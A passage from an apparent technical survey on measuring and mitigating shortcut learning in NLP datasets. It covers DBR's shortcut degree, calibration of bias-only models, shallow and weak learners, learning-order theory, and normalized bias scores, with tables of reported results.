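where $\bar p$ is the average probability, always $1/K$. Suppose that the classifier gives the three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The deviations from one third are 0.567, −0.283 and −0.283. Their squares add up to 0.482, and half of that is 0.24. If the classifier gives every label one third, the variance is 0. The largest possible value with three labels is one third, when one label gets all the probability.

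The idea is that a classifier with only three words to go on can be confident only if the words are strongly tied to a label. But the correct label appears nowhere in the formula, so a confident error gets the same variance as a confident success. The weighting scheme that Utama and colleagues describe relies instead on the probability of the correct label. The two measures can disagree completely:

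| Predicted probabilities | Correct label | Variance | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | first | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | second | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | first | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | any | 0 | 0.33 |

Which one is better depends on the use. For weighting, an example in the second row needs a low score, because the shortcut gives the wrong label and the main model should learn from the example as much as possible. DBR instead hides words from the main model, and there is a case for hiding words that point strongly to a label even when the label is wrong. Variance will flag them. The difference should be small for a classifier that is right 97% of the time. It would be large for the model of Utama and colleagues, which they chose to be right on only 60% to 70% of the examples it hadn't trained on.

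DBR then rescales the variances within each batch:

$$\hat{s}^2_i = \frac{s^2_i - \min_j s^2_j}{\max_j s^2_j - \min_j s^2_j}$$

The example with the lowest variance in its batch gets a shortcut degree of 0, and the one with the highest gets 1. If variances range from 0.02 to 0.24 in one batch and from 0.001 to 0.011 in a batch from a different dataset, an example with 0.13 in the first and one with 0.006 in the second both get 0.5, even though the classifier is fairly confident on the first example and close to guessing on the second.

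The shortcut degree can't be used to compare datasets. Even a dataset without any shortcuts would have an example with degree 1 in every batch, as long as the classifier's outputs varied at all. An example's degree can also change if it is placed in a different batch. Comparing datasets would require the raw variances, which depend on the number of labels $K$. Their maximum is $1/K$, which is 0.5 for QQP and 0.33 for MNLI.

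Other scores for single examples also have problems. Du and colleagues combined two signals. The first is 1 if either of the example's two highest-scoring words is in the top 5% by LMI, and 0 otherwise. The second is the cosine similarity between the attributions of the model after one epoch and those of the finished model, or 0 if the two predict different labels. They reasoned that models learn shortcuts early, so an example whose attributions hardly change after the first epoch was probably solved by a shortcut, but such an example might also just be easy.

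They ran a useful check by shuffling the finished scores among the examples. On the hard part of MNLI, their debiasing method raised BERT's accuracy from 75.4% to 77.1% with the real scores and lowered it to 73.7% with the shuffled ones. On HANS, though, it raised accuracy from 52.2% to 58.0% with the real scores and to 55.3% with the shuffled ones, so about half of the improvement didn't depend on knowing which examples contained shortcuts.

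*Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (2023) computes a shortcut degree from the confidence of a teacher model that reads the complete example. During training, it moves that amount from the correct label to an extra dummy label, which trains the main model to be less confident on that example. The teacher's confidence may come from understanding the example rather than from a shortcut, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *SEBRA*, drop the absolute scale and rank the examples within each class by shortcut strength, which they infer from how easily a network learns each one. A ranking makes finer distinctions than a division into biased and unbiased examples, but it is no more comparable across datasets than DBR's degree.

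In a natural dataset, researchers have no true value to check these scores against. Planting a shortcut would provide one, as it did for attribution methods. In one of the training sets in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals are men. If the set has as many attorneys as paralegals, a classifier given only whether the person is a man should predict the occupation correctly 95% of the time, and researchers can check their measure against that figure.

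### When the confidence is wrong

All the scores based on a bias-only model's probabilities rely on the model being well calibrated. Among the examples to which a well-calibrated model gives a label with a probability of 0.9, about 90% have that label. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens when a bias-only model is badly calibrated.

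They considered debiasing methods in which the main model ends up, in the ideal case, with probabilities proportional to

$$\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_b(y)},$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the best estimate from the complete example and $p_b(y)$ is the bias-only model's probability. The division removes the shortcut's contribution. Suppose that there are two labels and the complete example supports entailment with a probability of 0.8. If the bias-only model gives entailment 0.7, the ratios are $0.8/0.7 \approx 1.14$ for entailment and $0.2/0.3 \approx 0.67$ for the other label, and the main model still predicts entailment. If the bias-only model is overconfident and gives entailment 0.9, the ratios are 0.89 and 2, and the prediction flips.

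Xiong and colleagues proved that a flip of this kind happens exactly when the bias-only model gives the label a higher probability than the complete example justifies. This explains why debiasing often lowers accuracy on ordinary test data. They also proved that, once the calibration error exceeds a certain threshold, the larger the error, the less often the main model gives the answer that the genuine features support. The proof assumes that the shortcut features and the genuine features are independent given the label, which is a strong assumption for language.

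They then measured the calibration error (0 is perfect) of four common bias-only models on their training data, before and after correcting the probabilities with Dirichlet calibration. This method fits a small linear transformation to the logarithms of the probabilities.

| Bias-only model | Error before | Error after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only (FEVER) | 7.11 | 1.73 | 60.6% | 62.7% |
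| Overlap features (MNLI) | 9.83 | 4.47 | 54.8% | 69.9% |
| Hypothesis only (MNLI) | 3.01 | 0.87 | 63.8% | 64.0% |
| Shallow BERT (MNLI) | 7.41 | 1.45 | 63.2% | 63.4% |

The overlap model and the shallow BERT model were overconfident, while the hypothesis-only model was underconfident. The overlap model's accuracy rose by 15 points although its features stayed the same, so the original 54.8% was a serious underestimate of how well those features predict the label.

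Calibration also helped with debiasing. When Xiong and colleagues multiplied the two models' probabilities during training, calibrating the claim-only model raised accuracy on the first version of FEVER Symmetric from 62.0% to 65.9%. Calibrating the overlap model raised accuracy on HANS from 68.1% to 70.7%. One of the four debiasing methods they tried did worse on HANS after calibration, but that method has an extra trainable component that their theory doesn't cover. The gains in image classification were inconsistent.

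These findings fit poorly with the advice of Utama and colleagues, who wanted an overconfident bias-only model. They chose training settings under which the model gave more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9, even though at least 30% of its answers were wrong. They did this because a model from very early in training gave most of its predictions a probability of about 0.4, so its scores barely separated one example from another. But a model can separate examples without being overconfident. When Xiong and colleagues calibrated a shallow model of this kind, accuracy on HANS rose by 0.3 to 3.5 points with all three debiasing methods that their theory covers. The smallest of these gains could easily be due to chance.

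DBR's shortcut degree depends only on the classifier's confidence, so calibration should matter for it too. Temperature scaling, a simpler correction, divides the classifier's scores by a constant before the softmax and never changes which label scores highest. With a constant of 2, the probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 become 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16, and the variance falls from 0.24 to 0.09. Rescaling by batch undoes part of this, because it stretches the variances to fill the range from 0 to 1. It would also stretch the variances of a classifier that had barely learned anything. Li and colleagues don't report how well calibrated their classifier is. The theorems don't establish how much calibration matters for DBR, since it masks words and doesn't divide by the classifier's probabilities.

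### From the score to the mask

In its last step, DBR trains a new BERT model, the debiased one, on each original example and a copy in which the three selected words may be masked. The probability of masking is the example's shortcut degree, so an example with a degree of 0.8 is likely to lose its selected words. DBR redraws the masking at random every epoch, so the copies vary.

The training loss has two parts:

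$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\text{JSD}(p_{\text{masked}}, p_{\text{original}})$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the original example. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions for the two versions, which is 0 when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. It penalizes the model for changing its answer when the selected words are missing. The constant $\lambda$ is 1.5 for MNLI and QQP and 3 for FEVER.

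Li and colleagues chose random masking because they recognized that the selected words may be ones the model needs. In "The movie I saw last night is so excellent", a method that always masks the top words might remove "excellent", and with it the point of the sentence. They compared the two approaches:

| Test set | BERT | Always mask | Mask by shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (mismatched) | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.5% |
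| HANS | 62.4% | 67.4% | 68.6% |
| MNLI-hard | 77.0% | 78.0% | 78.8% |
| FEVER | 85.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| FEVER Symmetric, version 1 | 55.1% | 55.1% | 59.2% |
| FEVER Symmetric, version 2 | 63.1% | 64.9% | 66.4% |
| QQP | 91.0% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| PAWS | 33.5% | 41.2% | 41.8% |

The middle column shows how much the shortcut degree contributes. Masking the words in every example accounts for 5.0 of the 6.2 points gained on HANS and 7.7 of the 8.3 on PAWS. On FEVER and the first version of FEVER Symmetric, always masking brings no gain, and accuracy improves only when the degree is used to choose what to mask. Li and colleagues didn't try random degrees, so some of the benefit may come simply from masking less often.

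DBR is a respectable debiasing method for BERT-like models that researchers fine-tune for one task. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that such fine-tuning against shortcuts is rare for large language models. Among the BERT methods that Li and colleagues list, the best score on HANS is 68.7%, practically the same as DBR's 68.6%, but that method lost almost three points on ordinary MNLI data while DBR lost none. On PAWS, two older methods reached about 57% but lost four to six points on QQP. DBR's 41.8% clearly improves on 33.5%, but a model that labelled every pair a non-paraphrase would score about 69%.

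## How sample size, epochs and model size keep the model weak

When a bias-only model reads the whole example, researchers have to keep it too weak to learn the real task by limiting either its training or its size. A shallow model is a normal-sized network trained on few examples for few epochs. A weak learner has few parameters but may train on the full dataset.

Both methods assume that networks learn simple patterns first. A model may need only a few dozen examples to learn that "not" often goes with contradiction, but it needs many more to work out that people who sell sticks take money for them. Utama and colleagues describe large pretrained models as rapid surface learners for this reason. If they are right, a model early in training has learned the shortcuts but not the task, and a small enough network may never learn the task.

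It is easy to train a bias-only model too little or too much. If it has too little training, it guesses, and a dataset full of shortcuts appears to have none. The model can also learn the real task if it has too much training or too many parameters, and its accuracy then reflects more than shortcuts.

### A shortcut planted in MNLI

Utama and colleagues tested the assumption by planting a shortcut in MNLI. They added a digit to the hypothesis in 30% of the training examples, with 0 standing for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. They made four versions of the dataset, in which the digit matched the label in 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of those examples. In the 90% version, a random sample of 2,000 examples contains about 540 with the right digit and 60 with a wrong one.

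They tested BERT on the ordinary development set and on two altered copies, one with the right digit on every example and one with a wrong digit on every example. The copies differ only in the digit, so any gap in accuracy between them must come from the digit. A model that always follows the digit would score 100% on the first copy and 0% on the second. BERT came close to these scores early in training on the whole modified dataset, especially when the digit was right more often.

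Utama and colleagues then looked at two models with very little training:

| Training | Ordinary examples | Right digit | Wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples, 1 epoch | 40% | 93% | 5% |
| 2,000 examples, 3 epochs | 61% | 98% | 8% |

The first model had learned little besides the digit. Its 40% accuracy on ordinary examples is only slightly better than guessing and well below that of a hypothesis-only model, so it had not yet learned MNLI's natural shortcuts, let alone the task. A single digit is much easier to learn than cues spread over thousands of words and phrases, so BERT's learning the digit first doesn't prove that it also learns the natural shortcuts before the task.

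The second model was far more confident than the first and 21 points more accurate on ordinary examples, though it had processed only 6,000 examples, counting repeats, compared with 5,000 for the first. At this stage of training, a modest change in settings can greatly change accuracy.

### When the accuracy is a setting

To choose the settings for their real shallow models, Utama and colleagues searched all 20 combinations of 1 to 5 epochs and 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 examples. They wanted a model that was highly confident but right on only about 60% to 70% of the training examples it hadn't seen. They chose 2,000 examples and 3 epochs for MNLI, and 500 examples and 4 epochs for QQP. This rule is sensible for debiasing because it doesn't use challenge sets such as HANS, and it leaves the shallow model with plenty of errors for the main model to learn from.

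But because the rule sets the model's accuracy in advance, that accuracy is useless as a measure of the dataset. Suppose shortcuts can solve nearly all of one dataset and little of another. Researchers following the rule would train less on the first and more on the second, until both models scored between 60% and 70%.

The amount of training needed to reach the target could still be informative about a dataset's shortcuts. Counting repeated examples, the QQP model processed 2,000 examples and the MNLI model 6,000. Utama and colleagues attribute the difference to QQP being an easier task, but a task can be easy without containing many shortcuts. The search was also coarse, the sample size for MNLI was the largest they tried, and the confidence condition also affected the choice.

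Image researchers use similar rules. *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) stops training the biased model when it reaches a chosen training accuracy. On a version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, with an added shortcut, the images the model classified correctly at 75% training accuracy matched the images that fit the shortcut fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6. This is a good reason to stop at 75%, but the 75% accuracy doesn't show how strong the shortcut is.

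### A fixed protocol for comparing datasets

To compare datasets, researchers would have to fix the training setup and let the accuracy vary. They would use the same pretrained model, number of examples, number of epochs, learning rate and batch size for every dataset. They would choose these settings before seeing any accuracies and test each model on examples it hadn't seen. Since label distributions differ between datasets, they would also have to account for each dataset's majority baseline.

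In the survey by Poliak and colleagues, the four datasets without any gain were also the four smallest. Using the same sample size for every dataset would remove this problem. The problem is milder for DBR's classifier, which Li and colleagues trained on more examples for FEVER than for MNLI.

Batch size can affect how much a network relies on shortcuts. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits whose color was a shortcut to the label. Smaller batches reduced the networks' reliance on color, and random noise in the images increased it.

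Repeating the measurement at several sample sizes, such as 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, would be even better. If accuracy rises steeply and then levels off, that suggests a few strong cues. If it is still rising at the largest size, it's unclear what a slightly larger sample would have shown. A copy of each dataset with a planted digit would help check the method itself. If the model doesn't find the digit, its low accuracy on the original dataset is only weak evidence that the dataset lacks shortcuts.

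In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) used the same settings for MNLI, FEVER and QQP. This is fairly close to a fixed protocol, although their aim was debiasing. Their bias model is a small classifier that reads the output of the third of BERT's twelve layers, since the lower layers mainly encode words and grammar. It adds about 500,000 parameters and trains at the same time as the main model.

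To keep the bias model from learning difficult examples, they gave less weight to those on which the main model was still unsure. They also tried training it without this reweighting:

| Dataset | Accuracy with reweighting | Accuracy without reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 67.9% | 69.7% |
| FEVER | 70.8% | 85.7% |
| QQP | 87.6% | 92.9% |

FEVER's accuracy is 3 points higher than MNLI's with reweighting and 16 points higher without it. FEVER ranks higher either way, but the two reasonable protocols give very different estimates of how much more shortcut signal it contains. These accuracies are also measured on the training data, so they may include some memorization.

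Ghaddar and colleagues noticed that the bias model without reweighting did "undesirably well" on some difficult examples. For the pair "well his knees were bothering him yeah" and "He was in tip-top condition", it gave the correct label, contradiction, a probability of 0.77, which fell to about 0 with reweighting. The pair contains no negation and the sentences share hardly any words, so the model without reweighting may have begun to learn the real task. Another of their examples is less convincing because it includes the phrase "not to ask him to lift a finger", and "not" is a well-known shortcut to the same label.

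### Repeated runs and hard examples

A measurement should also give roughly the same result when someone repeats it. Utama and colleagues trained ten shallow models on MNLI, each with a different random sample of the training data and different starting weights for the classifier. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 65%, except for one run that stayed at 33%, the accuracy of random guessing.

They suggest that the failed run's sample may have contained too few examples with shortcuts. This is unlikely for any common shortcut. If a cue occurs in 10% of the training data, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about 200 examples with it, give or take 13. They also point out that BERT's results vary a lot between training runs, which is a more plausible explanation. For debiasing, it's enough to notice the failure and train another model. On an unfamiliar dataset, though, one run is not enough, because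 a failed run would look the same as a run on a dataset without shortcuts.

To find out what the shallow models had learned, Utama and colleagues divided MNLI's development set twice, once using a simple overlap model and once using a hypothesis-only model. Each time, they labelled the examples the model got right "easy" and the rest "hard".

| Simple model used for the division | Shallow models on easy examples | Shallow models on hard examples |
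|---|---|---|
| Overlap features | 79–85% | 56–59% |
| Hypothesis only | 72–77% | 48–50% |

The shallow models did much better on the easy examples in both divisions, so they seem to use both shortcuts. But they also did fairly well on the hard ones. They scored 48% to 50% on the examples that are hard for the hypothesis-only model, clearly above chance, which is about 33%. A model that used exactly the same cues as the hypothesis-only model would score 0% on these examples, because the hypothesis-only model got all of them wrong.

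The shallow models must therefore have learned something else. Some of it is probably word overlap, and some may be how the meanings of the sentences relate. Accuracy on examples that are hard for both simple models would help separate these explanations, but Utama and colleagues don't report it. Even that would not be conclusive, since the shallow models could also be using shortcuts that neither simple model covers.

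### Weakness through size

In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) limited the size of the network instead of its training. Their weak learner is a two-layer version of BERT with 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the usual model. They trained it on all of MNLI for three epochs, so it processed almost 200 times as many examples, counting repeats, as the shallow model of Utama and colleagues.

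| Test set | Weak learner | Full-sized BERT |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (matched) | 66.9% | 84.5% |
| HANS, where the overlap rule works | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| HANS, where the overlap rule fails | 0.4% | 26.7% |
| MNLI-hard | 46.7% | 77.0% |

The weak learner answered "entailment" for almost every pair in HANS. Its average over the two halves is 50%, the same as guessing, so the average doesn't show how consistently it follows the rule. On MNLI and MNLI-hard, its scores are close to those of the shallow models, even though the two methods limit the network in very different ways.

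Limiting model size has two advantages for measuring datasets. Sanh and colleagues didn't adjust the training to reach a chosen accuracy, so the weak learner's 66.9% on MNLI is a measured result. It also varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points over six runs. They used nearly the same settings on FEVER, where the weak learner scored 69.4%. The comparison is still imperfect, because each model trained on its whole dataset and MNLI is much larger than FEVER.

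Sanh and colleagues also added a digit representing a label to 20,000 MNLI examples. When the digit matched the correct label in 90% of the training examples, the weak learner's test accuracy fell to 0%. They describe the test digits as random, but a model that followed random digits would still be right a third of the time, so the 0% makes sense only if the test digits were always wrong. In either case, the weak learner clearly relied on the digit.

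They then examined 1,000 training examples that the weak learner got wrong with high confidence. In 46% of them it had predicted contradiction, and nearly all of these had a negation word in the hypothesis. In 51% it had predicted entailment, and in most of these the two sentences shared at least five words. Together, the two shortcuts fit 86% of the errors. One example pairs a premise in which Jon "stood in silence" with the hypothesis "Jon didn't say anything". The weak learner predicted contradiction, presumably because of "didn't".

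This is good evidence that the weak learner uses both shortcuts, but it doesn't show how much of the 66.9% they account for. One would expect to find misleading cues in confident errors, and Sanh and colleagues didn't examine the correct predictions in the same way. Sharing five words is also a loose criterion for long sentences. Sanh and colleagues noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" also often led the weak learner to predict contradiction, so there were probably more shortcuts than the two they counted.

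A weak learner's accuracy may also come partly from real skill. On the SQuAD dataset, where a system has to find the answer to a question in a passage, Sanh and colleagues' debiasing worked better when they combined it with ordinary training. They suggest that the weak learner had learned useful information that the main model should use too.

Experiments with weak learners of up to 41 million parameters showed the danger of too much capacity. In this method, the main model learns mostly from the weak learner's errors. With the largest weak learner, the main model scored 97% on the part of HANS where the overlap rule fails, but only 3% on the part where the rule works. It scored 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing. That weak learner had become confident and correct on so many examples that the main model learned mainly from the exceptions and came to treat overlap as a sign that the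 hypothesis does not follow.

A bias score would fail less visibly. As the weak learner grows, it becomes a better NLI model, so its accuracy rises even though the dataset hasn't changed. The accuracy alone doesn't show when the model has gone beyond shortcuts and started to learn the task.

### Availability and predictivity

The assumption that a network learns simple patterns first needs a definition of "simple". *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

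Researchers generated artificial data with two features, a genuine one that gave the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was less reliable. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its values by a constant, so that it took up more of the input. When it was available enough, networks relied on it more than on the genuine feature. In a similar test, the features were the colors of a circle and a square in a picture. The network relied on the color of the larger shape, even when the color of the smaller one predicted the label better.

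For a simplified two-layer ReLU network, their theory gives an exact condition. The shortcut has more influence than the genuine feature if

$$a_s\,\mu_s > a_c\,\mu_c,$$

where $a_s$ and $a_c$ are the factors that multiply the shortcut and the genuine feature, and $\mu_s$ and $\mu_c$ increase with their predictivity. A predictivity of 85% corresponds to $\mu = 1.04$ and one of 90% to $\mu = 1.28$. According to the theory, the less reliable feature therefore wins as soon as its factor is about 1.24 times as large. The result relies on several approximations, including a very wide network, so the exact threshold shouldn't be taken too seriously.

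Linear networks, which have no ReLU or similar function between their layers, hardly showed this bias. It appeared with a single hidden ReLU layer, like the one in DBR's classifier, and grew as Hermann and colleagues added layers. A simpler network is therefore not always more prone to shortcuts. This doesn't contradict the results of Sanh and colleagues, because both features in the artificial data were equally simple to compute and differed only in prominence. The genuine feature in NLI is a relation between two sentences, which a small network may not be able to compute.

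A feature's availability also doesn't determine whether it is a shortcut. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) bases its debiasing method on the view that networks favor strong features, whether genuine or shortcuts, and become biased only when the shortcut is stronger. If the genuine feature is highly available, a weak model will learn it early and reach high accuracy without relying on a shortcut.

### Tests of the learning order

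Hermann and colleagues studied networks that had finished training, but a shallow model depends on the order in which a network learns. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyzed this order with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks change during training. It divides what the network has to learn into separate components, and the remaining error in component $i$ after time $t$ is proportional to

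$$e^{-\eta\lambda_i t},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is the component's eigenvalue. Suppose that one component has an eigenvalue four times as large as another. When 37% of the error remains in the slower component, less than 2% remains in the faster one. For linear networks, Lim and colleagues proved that features shared by large groups of similar examples have large eigenvalues. A shortcut that fits most of the training data is such a feature.

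*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for a related model. A network learns the shortcut faster in early training if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c,$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the genuine feature, and $\alpha$ reflects how often the shortcut fits the label. If it fits 95% of the time, it needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the genuine feature. If it fits 60% of the time, it needs to be five times as strong. So a short training run favors shortcuts that are reliable as well as prominent.

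These analyses assume that the kernel stays fixed, which simplifies how networks learn. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) avoid this assumption in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They point out that popular debiasing methods had relied on assumptions about learning order without theoretical justification, and they supply a proof for one case. In their data, each input is a long list of 1s and −1s. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, so neither number alone helps predict it. The third number is a shortcut that usually equals the label.

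They proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the trained network is right on nearly all examples that fit the shortcut and wrong on nearly all that don't, even when there is enough data to learn the real rule if the shortcut were absent. With more exceptions, preliminary experiments suggest that the network eventually learns the rule as well, without forgetting the shortcut. This is the pattern a shallow model needs, but the network's task was to compare two numbers, which is very different from comparing two sentences.

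Experiments with images show that networks can learn shortcuts quickly. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), networks first trained on photos with an added texture that poorly predicted the label. When the texture and object then indicated different labels, the networks predicted the texture's label only 7% of the time. After one epoch on photos with a highly predictive texture, this rose to 83%. In the experiments with colored digits, Li, Gai and Zhang also found that networks learned color quickly and relied mainly on digit shape only later.

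### Fewer examples or fewer epochs

A shallow model is trained on a small sample for few epochs, but the two restrictions have different effects. *Echoes* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2023) studied them separately on two image datasets. In CelebA, the task was to recognize whether a person was smiling, and the shortcuts were gender and age. In UrbanCars, the task was to classify cars, and the shortcuts were the background and another object in the picture.

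They first trained networks on all the data for 30 epochs. After one or two epochs, the networks still made many errors on images that fit the shortcuts, so they hadn't fully learned those shortcuts. By the end, the networks had memorized the exceptions, the training images that contradicted the shortcuts. On CelebA, their error rate on these images was close to zero. Stopping early therefore wasn't a good solution, especially since there was no obvious way to choose when to stop without knowing which images were exceptions.

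Hu and colleagues then trained networks for 100 epochs on random parts of the data and tested them on new images that fit the shortcuts:

| Share of the training data | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.4% | 92.4% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 86.0% |
| 20% | 94.4% | 85.2% |
| 10% | 94.0% | 80.0% |

They concluded that part of the data is enough to learn the shortcuts, but the table only partly supports this. On images that fit the shortcuts, the shortcuts and the genuine features indicate the same label, so a network could do well with either. The comparison omits accuracy on images that contradict the shortcuts, which would have shown which features the networks used.

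A better argument for small samples, which Hu and colleagues also make, is that a network can't memorize examples it has never seen. Utama and colleagues benefit from this when they train on 2,000 examples and apply the model to the rest of MNLI. With so few training examples, several epochs do little harm, because the model can memorize only the exceptions in the sample.

### Exceptions to the assumption

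Lim and colleagues also found cases in which a network doesn't learn the shortcut first. In one, the task was to tell dogs from cats, and color was a shortcut because 95% of the cats and only 5% of the dogs were dark. A network with random starting weights relied on color, but one pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes both animals, relied more on genuine differences between them because pretraining had made these more available than color.

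In another experiment, Lim and colleagues trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with the background as the shortcut. They made the birds 40% smaller, which should have strengthened the shortcut. But the network first learned to call every bird a landbird, because most were. Early in training, its answers matched the true labels better than they matched the background, because landbirds were more common than land backgrounds. The background became the main influence only later. A shallow model from the early phase would have missed the shortcut, and its accuracy would mostly have reflected the share of landbirds in the data.

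Pretraining matters for language too, because BERT and its successors are trained on large amounts of text before they are trained on any NLI examples. When Utama and colleagues used BERT in 2020, NLI itself was hard enough that 2,000 examples taught the model mostly surface patterns. A current large language model can do NLI from instructions alone, so training it on only 2,000 examples would not keep it weak.

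## From accuracy to a bias score

A bias-only model's accuracy on new examples estimates how well one family of models, after a certain amount of training, can predict the label from $b(x)$. A different family or a different amount of training would give another number for the same dataset. The highest accuracy that any model could reach with these features is

$$A^* = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_y\, p(y \mid b(x))\right],$$

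the accuracy of a model that knows the true probabilities and always picks the likeliest label. Apart from luck on a finite test set, no trained model can beat $A^*$. The measured accuracy is therefore a lower bound on what a stronger model could extract from the same features, and the bound can be loose. Xiong and colleagues raised an overlap model's accuracy on MNLI by 15 points just by correcting its probabilities.

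The bound is informative about shortcuts only if $b(x)$ leaves out something the task requires. If a shallow model receives both sentences as input, $A^*$ is the best possible score on the task itself. If researchers adjust the training until the model reaches a chosen accuracy, that accuracy doesn't measure the dataset.

### Correcting for the majority baseline

With only the hypotheses, the fastText classifier that Liu and colleagues trained scored 67.2% on SNLI and 53.7% on MNLI. The majority baselines, $A_0$, are 34.3% and 35.4%. One correction divides the gain over the baseline by the largest possible gain:

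$$\frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

For SNLI the bias score is $(67.2 - 34.3)/(100 - 34.3)$, or 50%. For MNLI it is $(53.7 - 35.4)/(100 - 35.4)$, or 28%. The score is also the share of the majority baseline's errors that the bias-only model avoids.

Dividing by the possible gain can change how datasets rank. In the survey by Poliak and colleagues, the hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline by 34.7 points on SNLI and 21.1 on SPR. But SPR's majority baseline is 65.4%, so a model has much less to gain there than on SNLI. As a share of the possible gain, SPR ranks higher, at 61% to SNLI's 53%.

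Perfect accuracy may be out of reach, however, because some labels are wrong. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, point to an SNLI pair whose premise describes a woman laughing and whose hypothesis is "The woman is not laughing." The label is entailment. An alternative is to divide by the gain of a full-input model, which runs into the same wrong labels. The result depends on which full-input model one chooses:

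| Full-input model | SNLI: its accuracy | SNLI: bias score | MNLI (mismatched): its accuracy | MNLI (mismatched): bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 84.5% | 66% | 70.4% | 49% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 59% | 83.4% | 36% |
| RoBERTa | 91.7% | 57% | 87.2% | 33% |

The accuracies come from Liu and colleagues. For MNLI, they tested the full-input models on the mismatched set, where fastText scored 52.5% and the majority baseline is 35.2%.

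MNLI's score falls from 49% to 33% even though neither the dataset nor the bias-only model has changed. The largest possible gain is therefore the better default, with a full-input accuracy reported next to it. The 59% is not necessarily the share of BERT's gain that comes from shortcuts, because BERT may solve the same examples by comparing the sentences.

### Strong cues and common cues

Suppose that a dataset has three equally common labels and a bias-only model scores 54% on it, about what fastText scored on MNLI. If a fraction $q$ of the examples contains a perfect cue and the model guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

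$$q + \frac{1-q}{3},$$

which equals 54% when $q$ is 31%. But the accuracy would also be 54% if every example contained a weak cue that is right 54% of the time.

These datasets would need different treatment. Removing 31% of the examples would eliminate the perfect cue and leave a large clean dataset. Removing examples wouldn't work for the weak cue, because it appears in every one. But the weak cue gives the wrong answer on 46% of the training examples, so a model that learns it can still improve a lot by learning the task.

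Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Real World Debiasing*, separate the two properties. They measure the strength of a feature value $a$, which they call its magnitude, by how far the labels of the examples with that value differ from the labels overall:

$$\rho_a = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y)\,\|\,P(y \mid a)\big)$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. Prevalence is the share of examples with a feature value whose strength exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

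$$\text{Prv} = \sum_{a:\,\rho_a > \theta} P(a)$$

The perfect cue has infinite strength by this definition, because some labels never occur with it, and its prevalence is 31% at any threshold. The weak cue has a strength of 0.087 (using natural logarithms and assuming its errors fall equally on the other two labels). Its prevalence is 100% if $\theta$ is 0.05 and zero if $\theta$ is 0.1. A single prevalence figure can mislead as badly as a single accuracy, so it is better to report prevalence at several thresholds.

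Wang and colleagues found that prevalence is much lower in data that nobody designed to be biased. With a threshold of 0.1, it was 0.08 for the association between men and skateboards in COCO, a large photo collection, and 0.15 for race in COMPAS, a dataset of scores that predict whether convicted criminals will reoffend. It was 1 in benchmarks with deliberately built-in shortcuts. Two datasets are weak evidence about real data in general, but the difference is also expected mathematically, because a cue much rarer than its label can't be informative in most examples. If half the people in a set of photos are men and 4% of the photos show a skateboard, always with a man, then a skateboard makes it certain that the person is a man, but its absence only lowers the chance from 50% to 48%.

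Low prevalence is also a problem for bias-only models that read whole examples. Wang and colleagues argue that when most examples contain no strong cue, a model meant to learn the shortcut learns from those examples too. Its accuracy then partly reflects how well it has learned the genuine task.

For SNLI, the phrase patterns that Liu and colleagues collected provide something close to a prevalence curve. In a debiasing experiment, they removed every training example whose hypothesis contained at least one pattern that went with a single label more often than a chosen threshold. The share that they removed is the prevalence of cues above that strength:

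| The pattern goes with one label in more than | Training examples with at least one such pattern |
|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 96.0% |
| 60% of cases | 80.2% |
| 70% of cases | 56.2% |
| 80% of cases | 32.6% |

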